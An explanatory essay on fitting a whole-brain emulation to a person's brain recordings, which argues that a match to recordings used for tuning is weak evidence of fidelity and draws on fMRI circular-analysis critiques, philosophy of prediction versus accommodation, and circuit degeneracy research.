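# Fitting a brain emulation to a person's recordings, and holding recordings back to test it

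## The emulation, its adjustable numbers and the person's value signals

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of one brain, and so would respond to the world as the brain's owner did. Nobody has built one of a human brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that this was probably still a few decades away.

The usual plan has three stages. Researchers record the brain's activity while the person is alive. After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image the sections with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one section to the next. Then they turn the traced map into equations and run them on a computer. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged finely enough for this measures about one cubic millimetre.

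*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by running the same chain of causes, at whatever level of biological detail its builders have chosen. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

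Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, make a similar point with weather forecasting. One forecaster extrapolates from the last few days' temperature and rainfall, and another simulates the air currents. Their forecasts for tomorrow may well agree, but Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to hold up better in conditions that nobody adjusted it for.

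The difference between an emulation and a program that only predicts behavior matters when the question is what someone wants. A program could learn to output the price a woman would pay for a chocolate bar without containing anything that resembles wanting chocolate, whereas an emulation should contain whatever in her brain produces that wanting.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes a signal to another. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026), it doesn't show how excitable each type of cell is, how strongly a single synapse acts, how quickly a cell adds up its inputs, or how fast synapses change with learning. These properties depend heavily on molecules such as receptors and ion channels, but electron microscope images show shapes and barely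 show these molecules. Methods that label proteins in the tissue should narrow the gap, but nobody has tried them on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

A free parameter is a number in the model that no direct measurement has fixed, so the builder can adjust it. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system to build a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They had no measurements of each type's time constant (how quickly its voltage responds to input) or resting voltage, or of the strength of one synapse between each pair of connected types, which left 734 free parameters. The number is this low because they assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike. That assumption suits the fly's visual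 system, where the same small circuit repeats across columns. It would be harder to defend for a person, because part of what made her brain distinctive may lie in differences between cells of the same type.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 fly neurons with a single free parameter. A spike in one neuron raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the next neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The free parameter is the size of the voltage change from one synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts because, at about that value, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove a feeding motor neuron to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. The rest of the model came from the wiring, from predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter,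 or from earlier work on flies.

Changing such numbers sometimes has little effect. When Shiu and colleagues moved theirs by 30% in either direction, the share of the model's predictions that agreed with experiments fell from 91% to 85% or 88%. Liu found a larger effect in a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that links smells to reward and punishment. The model had to learn sixty odours one after another, and Liu compared the fly's real wiring at one stage of the circuit with a shuffled version. Accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring when Liu tuned the unmeasured numbers separately for each wiring, but 0.09 lower when Liu restricted them to values that independent data allow. When Liu set the mix of active cells to the one that imaging of real flies implies, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Liu reads this as a fault of the model, since real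 flies do learn.

Theoretical work supports this. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different cell and synapse properties, and reports that the wiring often isn't enough to determine how a network behaves, even when its task is known. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data. Builders therefore choose something the finished model should do and adjust the free parameters until the model does it. For an emulation of a particular person, the obvious target is that person's own recorded brain activity.

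### What a living person can leave behind

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, is the main way to record activity across a whole human brain. It measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by a few seconds. Each reading averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltage changes with electrodes on the scalp. It tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it even less precisely than fMRI does.

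Electrodes inside the skull can pick out single neurons, but only a few of the brain's roughly 86 billion at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe probes that surgeons inserted during brain operations, which recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for ten to twenty minutes. When they wrote, three people with quadriplegia had received Neuralink's implant, which has 1,024 electrodes and records during daily life. They think that the trade-off between detail and coverage in humans is fundamental, and that recording every neuron of a living human brain will remain infeasible.

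Doctors put electrodes into the brain for medical reasons or in trials with patients, so a healthy person who wanted to leave recordings for a future emulation would leave mostly fMRI and EEG. Zanichelli and colleagues consider these too coarse to supply the detail an emulation needs. A builder can still use them for tuning. With fMRI, for example, the builder can calculate the BOLD signal that the simulated neurons should produce and adjust the model until the calculated signal matches the recorded one. But the BOLD signal is a blurred sum of neural activity, so many different patterns of firing could produce it.

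### Measuring what something is worth to someone

The most important recordings here are those of the brain made while the person evaluates things. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular person, and researchers infer it from what the person chooses, pays or says. Asking people what they would pay works badly, because they lose nothing by overstating or understating the amount. The standard solution is an auction devised by the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak.

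In the version described in *The Fox and the Grapes*, participants saw 44 snacks one by one and stated the most they would pay for each, between €0 and €4. At the end, each participant drew a card to pick one snack and rolled dice to set its price. They bought the snack at that price if their stated maximum was at least as high, and otherwise bought nothing.

Under these rules, it is best to state exactly what the snack is worth to you. Suppose it is worth €2. If you state €3 and the dice set a price of €2.50, you have to pay more than the snack is worth to you. If you state €1 and the dice set a price of €1.50, you miss a snack you would happily have bought at that price. The amount you state affects only whether you buy, and the dice set the price, so you cannot gain by stating anything except €2.

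In another version, described in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, hungry participants bid on 60 foods. They could bid as low as minus $3 to state how much money they would demand before eating something they disliked, so the bids measure aversion on the same scale as liking.

To find a value signal, researchers record the brain while the person looks at each item, then search for places where activity rises and falls with the bids. They repeatedly find such activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives a lot of the chemical messenger dopamine. Because the exact map depends somewhat on the task, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, pooled only studies that used the bidding auction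 when they looked for a core valuation system. Researchers can also use this method with recordings other than fMRI. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, participants bid up to 200 New Taiwan dollars for snacks while researchers recorded electrical activity from the frontal cortex.

Motivation is the readiness to act, and to put in effort, for something one values, and a person can value something without being motivated to get it. Someone may bid €3 for a plate of dumplings but not walk ten minutes in the rain to get it, and a depressed person may agree that it would be nice to see a friend but not pick up the phone. The bidding task mainly measures value and reflects motivation only slightly, because a bid takes just one movement of the hand. *Studying Food Reward and Motivation in Humans* accordingly uses bids as its measure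 of reward value. Wanting something, in the everyday sense, involves both value and motivation, so an emulation could get a person's valuations right and her motivation wrong.

### Fitting, checking and fidelity

Calibration, also called fitting or tuning, means setting a model's free parameters so that its output matches recorded data. Linssen and Koene describe validation broadly, as finding out whether a model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. For an emulation, it is more useful to define validation strictly, as checking the finished model against data that played no part in building it. Shiu and colleagues calibrated their fly model by setting its one free parameter to 0.275 millivolts, then validated it by comparing 164 of its predictions with experiments. They chose that value so that the feeding neuron would respond strongly when sugar-sensing neurons fired at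 100 spikes a second, so that response is part of the calibration.

It is easy to confuse the recordings used to fit an emulation with those used to test it. Zanichelli and colleagues write that recordings of brain activity constrain the fitting of the parameters, and that "the same recordings" then serve as the benchmark the emulation has to match. A few paragraphs later they describe testing against held-out activity, meaning recordings that the builders kept out of the fitting.

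Linssen and Koene have thought most about what a test of an emulation should include. They define fidelity as "the degree of correspondence between characteristics of the real person" and the emulation made from that person's brain scans, and they propose two layers of tests. The first layer covers network dynamics, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose technical faults, such as neurons firing in artificial unison because the simulation's time steps are too long. But the results are hard to interpret, because nobody can yet tell in general what a pattern of spikes means.

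The second layer concerns behaviour. Linssen and Koene suggest mazes, memory and language tests, planning puzzles, and questions about the person's own past. Most of their examples measure skill or memory, and they give much less attention to what the person wants. They discuss needs and desires only to warn that these may shift after the move out of a biological body, and they suggest testing straight after the upload, before such changes build up. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

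They write that the tests should inform a correspondence between model and original, "rather than being itself a score to improve", and this remark deserves more weight than they give it. Their simple case is a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should read with the same difficulty, so a better reading score would count against it. But a builder can also treat a test as a score to improve by adjusting the model until the correspondence itself looks good. Their own proposal invites this, because they want the tests to guide design decisions and speak of optimising models for the highest fidelity that a budget allows. A builder who adjusts the model in this way has used the test for calibration, whatever the test is called.

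Suppose a woman called Ruth hopes that someone will one day emulate her brain. Over two years she spends twenty sessions in an fMRI scanner. In fourteen she rests, watches films, listens to stories, memorises word lists or taps her fingers. In four she bids for snacks under the auction rules above. In the other two she repeatedly decides whether to squeeze a hand grip hard for prizes of different sizes. She has no medical need for electrodes in her brain, so there are no recordings of single neurons. After her death a laboratory scans her brain and reconstructs the wiring. Its engineers still have to set a vast number of free parameters, and they have good reason to use all twenty sessions of recordings to do it.

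Researchers adjust the emulation's numbers until it fits Ruth's recordings. Ruth once bid nearly as much as she could for salted almonds. When the researchers show the emulation a picture of them, the calculated signal in its ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises, as hers did. For liquorice the signal falls, as hers did. What does this match show about whether the emulation wants what Ruth wanted?

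## Why matching a signal the model was tuned to is weak evidence

Matching a signal the emulation was tuned to shows very little, because the engineers could probably have got the same match from an emulation with quite different desires. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A positive pregnancy test is good evidence because nearly all pregnant women get one and very few other women do. If nine in ten women who weren't pregnant also tested positive, a positive result would be weak evidence of pregnancy.

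An emulation of Ruth is faithful if it values what she valued and would make the efforts she would have made. Its match with the recordings from her bidding sessions supports faithfulness only if a faithful emulation was more likely to match than an unfaithful one. But the engineers tune whatever emulation they have until it matches well. Suppose they made errors in tracing the connections that lead from valuing the almonds to reaching for the bowl. If the calculated signal stays flat when they show this emulation a picture of almonds, they adjust its free parameters until the signal rises, just as they would with a perfect tracing. They get a good match either way, so the match is only weak evidence that the emulation is faithful.

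The most disputable step in the argument is the claim that tuning can make an unfaithful emulation match the recorded signal. This is plausible for fMRI, since many patterns of firing give the same BOLD signal. Different circuits can also produce the same activity, even neuron by neuron. But the claim is false for some models, and the best objection to the argument starts from those models.

### The argument in odds

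Bayes's rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance that a faithful emulation matches ÷ chance that an unfaithful one matches)

Suppose an outside reviewer initially gives Ruth's emulation a 0.2 probability of being faithful, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that after tuning, 95% of faithful emulations and 90% of unfaithful ones would match her bidding sessions. A match then multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26 and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.21.

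Now suppose the engineers tune the emulation on Ruth's other sixteen sessions and hold back the four bidding sessions. A faithful emulation will match the bidding sessions less reliably than before, because nobody has corrected its small errors on them, so assume a pass rate of 0.8. An unfaithful emulation now has to get Ruth's tastes right without having been adjusted to them, so assume a pass rate of 0.1. A pass is then 8 times as likely if the emulation is faithful, which raises the odds that it is faithful from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67. The held-back sessions are a much better test, even though a faithful emulation fails it more often.

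These pass rates are invented, and nobody could measure them today, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures. As long as tuning brings both pass rates close to 1, their ratio is also close to 1.

Failure to match after tuning is stronger evidence than success. With the same figures, 5% of faithful emulations and 10% of unfaithful ones would fail to match the bidding sessions even after tuning, so a failure halves the odds that the emulation is faithful and lowers the probability to 0.11. If engineers can't get a match however they adjust the emulation, something is probably wrong with it.

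### How much noise a model can fit

Part of what a tuned model matches is noise. A formula gives the size of that part for a linear model, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a builder has the response of one small region of Ruth's brain on 40 trials, with a different snack on each. The builder tries to predict the response from ten properties of the snack, such as its sweetness, saltiness and price, each with its own weight. Suppose also that this region has nothing to do with snacks and its readings are pure noise. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a model reproduces. If k is the number of weights and n the number of trials, and the model also has an adjustable constant, then on average the best fit to pure noise has

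R-squared = k ÷ (n − 1)

With ten weights and 40 trials, the R² expected from fitting pure noise is 10 ÷ 39, or about 0.26. The correlation between the fitted and recorded responses is the square root of that, about 0.5, which could be mistaken for a real effect.

Once the model's constant matches the average, 40 numbers can still vary in 39 independent directions. Each weight lets the model match the data exactly along one of them. Pure noise varies equally in all 39 on average, so ten weights reproduce an average of ten thirty-ninths of its variance. Twenty weights would reproduce about half, and 39 would reproduce all of it.

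None of this carries over to new data. If Ruth saw the same 40 snacks again, the model's predictions would on average be uncorrelated with her new responses. Their squared errors would be about a quarter larger than if the builder had predicted the average response every time.

An emulation is not linear, and no formula of this kind exists for it. Strengthening a synapse may do nothing until the receiving neuron reaches its threshold, and then change the activity of the whole network. So a free parameter doesn't correspond to one direction in the data. Some parameters may have almost no effect on the BOLD signal and so hardly help to fit noise, while others may help far more than a single weight could. Even one parameter can fit a lot of data. For example, a sine wave with an adjustable frequency can pass above or below any number of suitably placed points, in any pattern. How much noise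 an emulation fits also depends on the parameters' starting values, the limits the engineers place on them and how long they go on adjusting. Because the blood response is slow, neighbouring fMRI readings resemble each other, so 40 readings contain fewer than 40 independent pieces of information.

Counting parameters can also make a model look worse than it is. *What is overfitting* (2021), a talk on the philosophy of machine learning, discusses models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict new data well. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it is puzzling if you expect simpler models to do better. So a large number of parameters or a close fit isn't enough to tell whether an emulation has overfitted.

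Engineers can still estimate how flexible an emulation is by shuffling Ruth's recorded responses, so that the response to almonds is paired with liquorice and so on, and tuning the emulation again from the start. If it matches the shuffled recordings about as well as it matched the real ones, it would have matched almost anything. The drawback is that the engineers would have to repeat the whole tuning several times.

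### The same mistake in brain imaging

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 100,000. Researchers usually pick the voxels that interest them and then analyse those in detail. If they use the same data for both steps, the noise that helped a voxel get picked also inflates the final result. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

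In one study, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers tested whether activity in part of the temporal lobe revealed which judgement a person was making. They chose voxels using all the scanner runs, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It was right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But random numbers put through the same steps gave equally good results, because the even runs had already helped to choose the voxels. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance, both on the random numbers and on which judgement people were making. The classifier could still tell what category of object they were looking at about 75% of the time.

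A second demonstration used a simulated brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. The analysis selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. Even though the true difference between A and B was zero, it came out as statistically significant in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would give about five.

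Of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it pushes results towards what the researchers were looking for. They don't conclude that the main claims of all these papers are wrong, since the distortion may often be small or affect a side issue.

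Selecting voxels is a crude form of tuning, because it gives each chosen voxel a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Tuning with continuous weights can distort the results even more. A linear classifier with 100 voxels can always separate 100 recordings into two groups perfectly, even if the groups don't differ at all. Kriegeskorte and colleagues write that neuroscientists widely understand that a classifier mustn't be tested on its own training data, and that they themselves knew of no published study that had done so. A laboratory that tuned an emulation to Ruth's bidding sessions and then offered the match as proof of fidelity would be making this more obvious mistake.

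Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because some published correlations looked impossibly high. Two noisy measurements can't correlate perfectly even if the things they measure do. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is roughly how closely repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at 0.8 at best and fMRI measures at about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about 0.74. Many studies linking personality or emotion to brain activity had reported higher correlations, one of them 0.96.

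Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 such papers how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had searched for voxels whose activity correlated strongly with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. When Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with ten people and 10,000 voxels, it produced very high correlations. They also obtained a correlation of −0.87 between the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, and a set of share prices by searching 3,315 shares over ten trading days and keeping those that fitted best. They recommended choosing voxels using half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half.

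Several statisticians and neuroscientists objected, mostly to Vul et al.'s tone or diagnosis. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought that the argument was overstated and amounted to points the field already knew, and that the call for corrections cast unfair suspicion on sound methods. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009) describes the problem as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor special to fMRI. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, a real but modest correlation passes a strict threshold only when noise exaggerates it.

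Yarkoni's diagnosis also applies to Ruth, who left only four sessions of bidding. If engineers try many settings and keep only those that meet a strict standard on these sessions, they will tend to keep settings that scored well partly because of noise. The emulation may still have captured something real about her tastes. Vul and colleagues likewise suspected that many of the inflated correlations reflected a real but much weaker relationship, but the inflated figure doesn't show how strong that relationship is.

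Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related form of circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies over the previous decade. In these studies, researchers presented results as discoveries when they already followed from known facts. He recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark model that contains only the known facts. For Ruth, a good benchmark would be an emulation built from someone else's brain and tuned to Ruth's recordings in the same way. If it matched her value signals as well as her own emulation did, the match would not depend on anything specific to her brain. The benchmark would also replace the invented figure of 0.90 with a rough measurement.

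### When tuned agreement does count

The argument seems too strong, because scientists routinely fit numbers to data and are often right to treat the result as well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name "null support thesis" for the extreme view that a theory never gains support from data it was built to fit. The philosopher Ronald Giere defended this view, arguing that such data had no chance of refuting the theory.

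Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. You draw a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and 30% are black. You then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. You built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet they support it very well. Deborah Mayo's even simpler case is the average of a class's test scores. It fits the scores because you calculated it from them, and it is certainly correct.

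According to Mayo, Giere confused two claims. A hypothesis built from the data will fit whatever the data turn out to be, but it doesn't follow that it will fit even if it is false. A false average would not fit the students' scores, but Ruth's emulation would probably match her recordings even if it were unfaithful. Mayo's example shows why it matters what an unfaithful emulation could have matched, which depends on how rigid the emulation is.

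Take ten snacks, and record only whether Ruth's value signal rises or falls for each. There are 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose one emulation has so few free parameters that it can produce only four of them, and one of the four is Ruth's. Another emulation can produce all 1,024. After tuning, both match her perfectly. But if the rigid emulation had nothing to do with Ruth, it would have had only about a 0.4% chance of being able to match her, so its match is strong evidence. The flexible emulation was certain to match. (The real chance for the rigid one would be higher than 0.4%, since most people like some of the same snacks.)

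Shiu and colleagues' fly model is close to the rigid extreme because it has only one free parameter. They didn't tune it on the predictions they used for validation. If they had, most of the agreement would still have been evidence for the model. Moving the parameter by 30% lowered agreement by at most six percentage points, so choosing the best-fitting value within that range could have added only about that much. An emulation of a human brain would have far more unmeasured parameters, unless its builders treated all neurons of a type as alike, which would risk losing some of what set Ruth apart.

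### Worrall on what the data were needed for

The philosopher John Worrall divides a scientific theory into a core and a set of free parameters that the core leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his examples, the theory that light is a wave. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but you can calculate it by shining the light through two slits and measuring the spacing of the bright and dark bands. Assuming that light is a wave, the bands support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength, but evidence for the assumption has to come from somewhere else.

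The core of Ruth's emulation is the traced wiring and the builders' choice of which biological details to simulate. Her bidding sessions show which settings are best if the core is right, but they don't show that it is right. If it is wrong, the best settings may only be the ones that hide its faults most effectively.

Worrall's test is whether the builders needed the data to fix a parameter, not whether they used them. The planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth moves round the Sun and regularly passes other planets. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to reproduce the backward motion. The motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory much better, although both theories fit it. Similarly, if the response to almonds rose at every plausible setting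 of Ruth's emulation, the rise would follow from the core, and it would count as evidence even if the engineers had included the almond trials in the tuning. They could check this by running the emulation at many settings before tuning it.

On this view, it doesn't matter when the recordings were made. As Dellsén (2025) recounts in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, early writers on prediction often counted only facts discovered after the theory as predictions. By that definition, none of Ruth's recordings could test her emulation, because all of them will be older than it, possibly by decades.

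Old recordings can test Ruth's emulation if they had no influence on how anyone built it. Patrick Maher has an example that makes time order look important. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the last toss, because guessing 99 tosses by luck is practically impossible, so she must have a reliable method. Worrall (2014) replies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account, properly analysed, reveals no scientifically significant way in which time order matters. Her list would be just as impressive if she had written it after the tosses without any access to the results, and the same reasoning applies to the recordings.

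Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched then seems almost as trustworthy about the next toss as the person who predicted them all. Lange thinks this is because we no longer take the results to be an arbitrary list. The rule "they alternate" is also rigid, since a rule that simple could have fitted hardly any other sequence.

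### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because a theory can't have overfitted data that its author didn't use. But a scientist who guards against overfitting in other ways can learn from the fit itself.

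One safeguard is a criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) explains how it uses the data to estimate how accurately a fitted curve will predict new data. You take the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, and subtract the number of adjustable parameters. In the example of 40 noisy trials, an R-squared of 0.26 raises the logarithm by about 5.9. After subtracting 10 for the ten weights, the model correctly scores worse than one that always predicts the average, and the builder needs no new trials to find this out.

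The subtraction is hard to do for an emulation, because nobody knows how many weights its many interacting parameters are equivalent to. Builders would have to rely on other safeguards, such as keeping each parameter within the range that independent measurements allow. Such limits can reverse a conclusion, as they did when Liu compared the fly's real wiring with a shuffled version.

Even perfect protection against overfitting would leave much of the problem in place. It would ensure that the emulation matched Ruth's real value signal rather than the noise, and that it would match new recordings of the same kind. But an unfaithful emulation can do both. For example, it could have a realistic ventromedial prefrontal cortex but no working route from there to action. Its value signal for almonds would match the one recorded from Ruth in the scanner, but it would never fetch any. Hitchcock and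 Sober's point is about whether a model will predict well, and a claim of fidelity goes further than that.

### Steele and Werndl on using the same data twice

Climate scientists face a similar question. Their models contain numbers that physics doesn't determine precisely, such as how strongly aerosols (small particles in the air) cool the planet. They set these numbers by matching past temperatures, and many believe that this match can't then count in the model's favour. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this rule is far from obviously right.

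Steele and Werndl point to Harvey and Kaufmann's comparison of two kinds of model of the past two and a half centuries of warming. One kind included both natural and human influences on the climate, and the other included only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann tried a range of values for the strength of the aerosols and for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and all the best-performing versions included natural influences. The same temperature records thus narrowed down the aerosol figure and favoured one kind of model over the other. Steele and Werndl see nothing wrong with using the records for both purposes.

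Their justification is the way Bayesians calculate the probability of the data under a model with free parameters:

probability of the data under the model = sum over all settings of (probability of the data at that setting × prior probability of that setting)

This is an average over all the settings that seemed possible beforehand, weighted by how plausible each was, whereas tuning uses only the best setting. In the example with ten snacks, suppose each emulation's possible patterns are equally likely beforehand. The rigid emulation gives Ruth's pattern a probability of 1 in 4, and the flexible one gives it 1 in 1,024. The data therefore favour the rigid emulation by 256 to 1, even though both match perfectly after tuning.

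A model can also gain support if the settings that make it match are more plausible than a rival's. Steele and Werndl imagine a climate model that matches the past only if aerosols cool the planet much more than physical estimates suggest. The data would then favour a rival that matches with cooling in line with those estimates.

Ruth's bidding sessions still contain evidence about whether the emulation's core is right, even if the engineers use them for tuning. Reporting just the match after tuning loses most of that evidence, because it describes only the best setting. To recover it, the engineers would have to measure how well the emulation matches on average across all plausible settings. Even twenty free parameters with ten possible values each give 10^20 settings. Statistical methods can estimate the average from a much smaller sample, but each setting sampled requires another run of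 a simulated human brain, and the result depends on judgements about which settings were plausible before tuning.

Steele and Werndl add two warnings. The first is that evidence shouldn't raise our confidence again once we have taken it into account. A detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring at the scene gets no new reason for suspicion by looking at the same earring again. If Ruth's engineers chose their type of model because earlier versions reproduced value signals like hers, their initial confidence in it already reflects some of the evidence that a match to her signals would provide.

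Steele and Werndl also distinguish comparing two models from showing that a model is right. The climate comparison had two well-defined rivals. The alternatives to Ruth's emulation being faithful include every way it could be unfaithful, even ways nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate how probable the recordings would be under those. Steele and Werndl rightly stress that separate data don't solve this problem. The figure of 0.1 for how often an unfaithful emulation passes on reserved recordings is a guess too, but it is easier to improve, because builders can make emulations with known faults, keep the reserved recordings away from all of them, and count how many pass.

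In later work, Steele and Werndl take a middle position on the ban on using data twice. They call it too crude in *Model-Selection Theory*. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they find that some standard statistical tests break it, while cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, preserves some of the intuition behind it.

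### How far the claim holds

Matching a signal the model was tuned to can still test the model's fidelity. It does so when a model with one free parameter matches hundreds of independent results, when an emulation produces the response at every plausible setting, or when engineers can compare the average fit of rival models.

A good match would be weak evidence that the emulation Ruth's engineers would probably build is like her. They would have a vast number of unmeasured parameters and four sessions of coarse recordings of bidding, and would report how well the final version matched those sessions. An emulation with serious faults in what it wants could very likely match them just as well. Tuning might still make the emulation more like Ruth, since the recordings contain information about her, but the engineers would need other evidence to find out whether it had.

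## Different circuits that produce the same recordings

An emulation that avoids overfitting can still work by the wrong mechanism, because different circuits, or one circuit with different settings, can produce the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. More trials of the same kind help against overfitting, because the noise changes from trial to trial, but they can't rule out a wrong mechanism that produces the right signal every time.

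### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known demonstration concerns a small cluster of neurons that drives movements of the lobster's stomach. Three groups of cells in the cluster repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed, and used five or six versions of each neuron. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

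About four million of these, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then used recordings of 99 lobsters to calculate the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and of each burst, and kept only the circuits that fell within all 15 ranges. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still appeared at every strength from weakest to strongest. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, was weak in 99.9% of the surviving circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

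Tightening the standard further made little difference. Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-paced rhythm and found 633 that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. The strengths of most synapses in that group still varied over the full range.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether the circuits of real animals vary as much as these simulations suggest. Their objection matters for biology but much less for Ruth's engineers, because even if living brains never use most of the settings that produce the right rhythm, a tuning procedure could still end up at one of those unused settings.

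Degeneracy can also be harmless. If two settings of Ruth's emulation behaved alike in every situation, the engineers could choose either. The choice matters when the settings agree in the recorded situations but differ in others. Prinz and colleagues point out that chemical modulators make the real circuit produce many different rhythms, and that requiring the model circuits to behave properly under modulators might rule more of them out. Two emulations might likewise make the same snack choices in the scanner but behave differently when Ruth is exhausted or frightened.

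### Stiff and soft directions

The emulation's settings together form one point in a space with an axis for each free parameter. Moving the point in a "stiff" direction quickly ruins the match with the recordings, while moving it in a "soft" (or "sloppy") direction barely changes the match.

A direction usually combines several parameters. Suppose the calculated response to almonds is proportional to the strength of a synapse times the excitability of the neuron that receives it. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the response unchanged, so that direction is soft. Doubling both quadruples the response, so that direction is stiff. The recordings therefore determine the product but not the individual factors.

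Near the best-fitting point, the harm done by moving away is approximately

extra error = ½ × (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

where each d is the distance moved in one direction and λ is that direction's stiffness. Take a stiff direction with λ = 100 and a soft one with λ = 0.01. Moving 1 unit in the soft direction adds the same error as moving 0.01 units in the stiff one. The recordings therefore locate the emulation a hundred times less precisely in the soft direction.

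Tuning also moves the settings very slowly in soft directions. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps that reduce the error. After t steps of size η, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the original distance to the best fit remains. With η = 0.01, one step covers the whole distance in the stiff direction above, but after 1,000 steps about 90% of the distance in the soft direction remains. The final settings in soft directions therefore depend mostly on the engineers' starting guess.

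According to Liu, circuit models typically have a few stiff directions and many soft ones. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the lobster circuit with different settings and similar rhythms. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties, which suggests that the synaptic parameters may be the softer ones.

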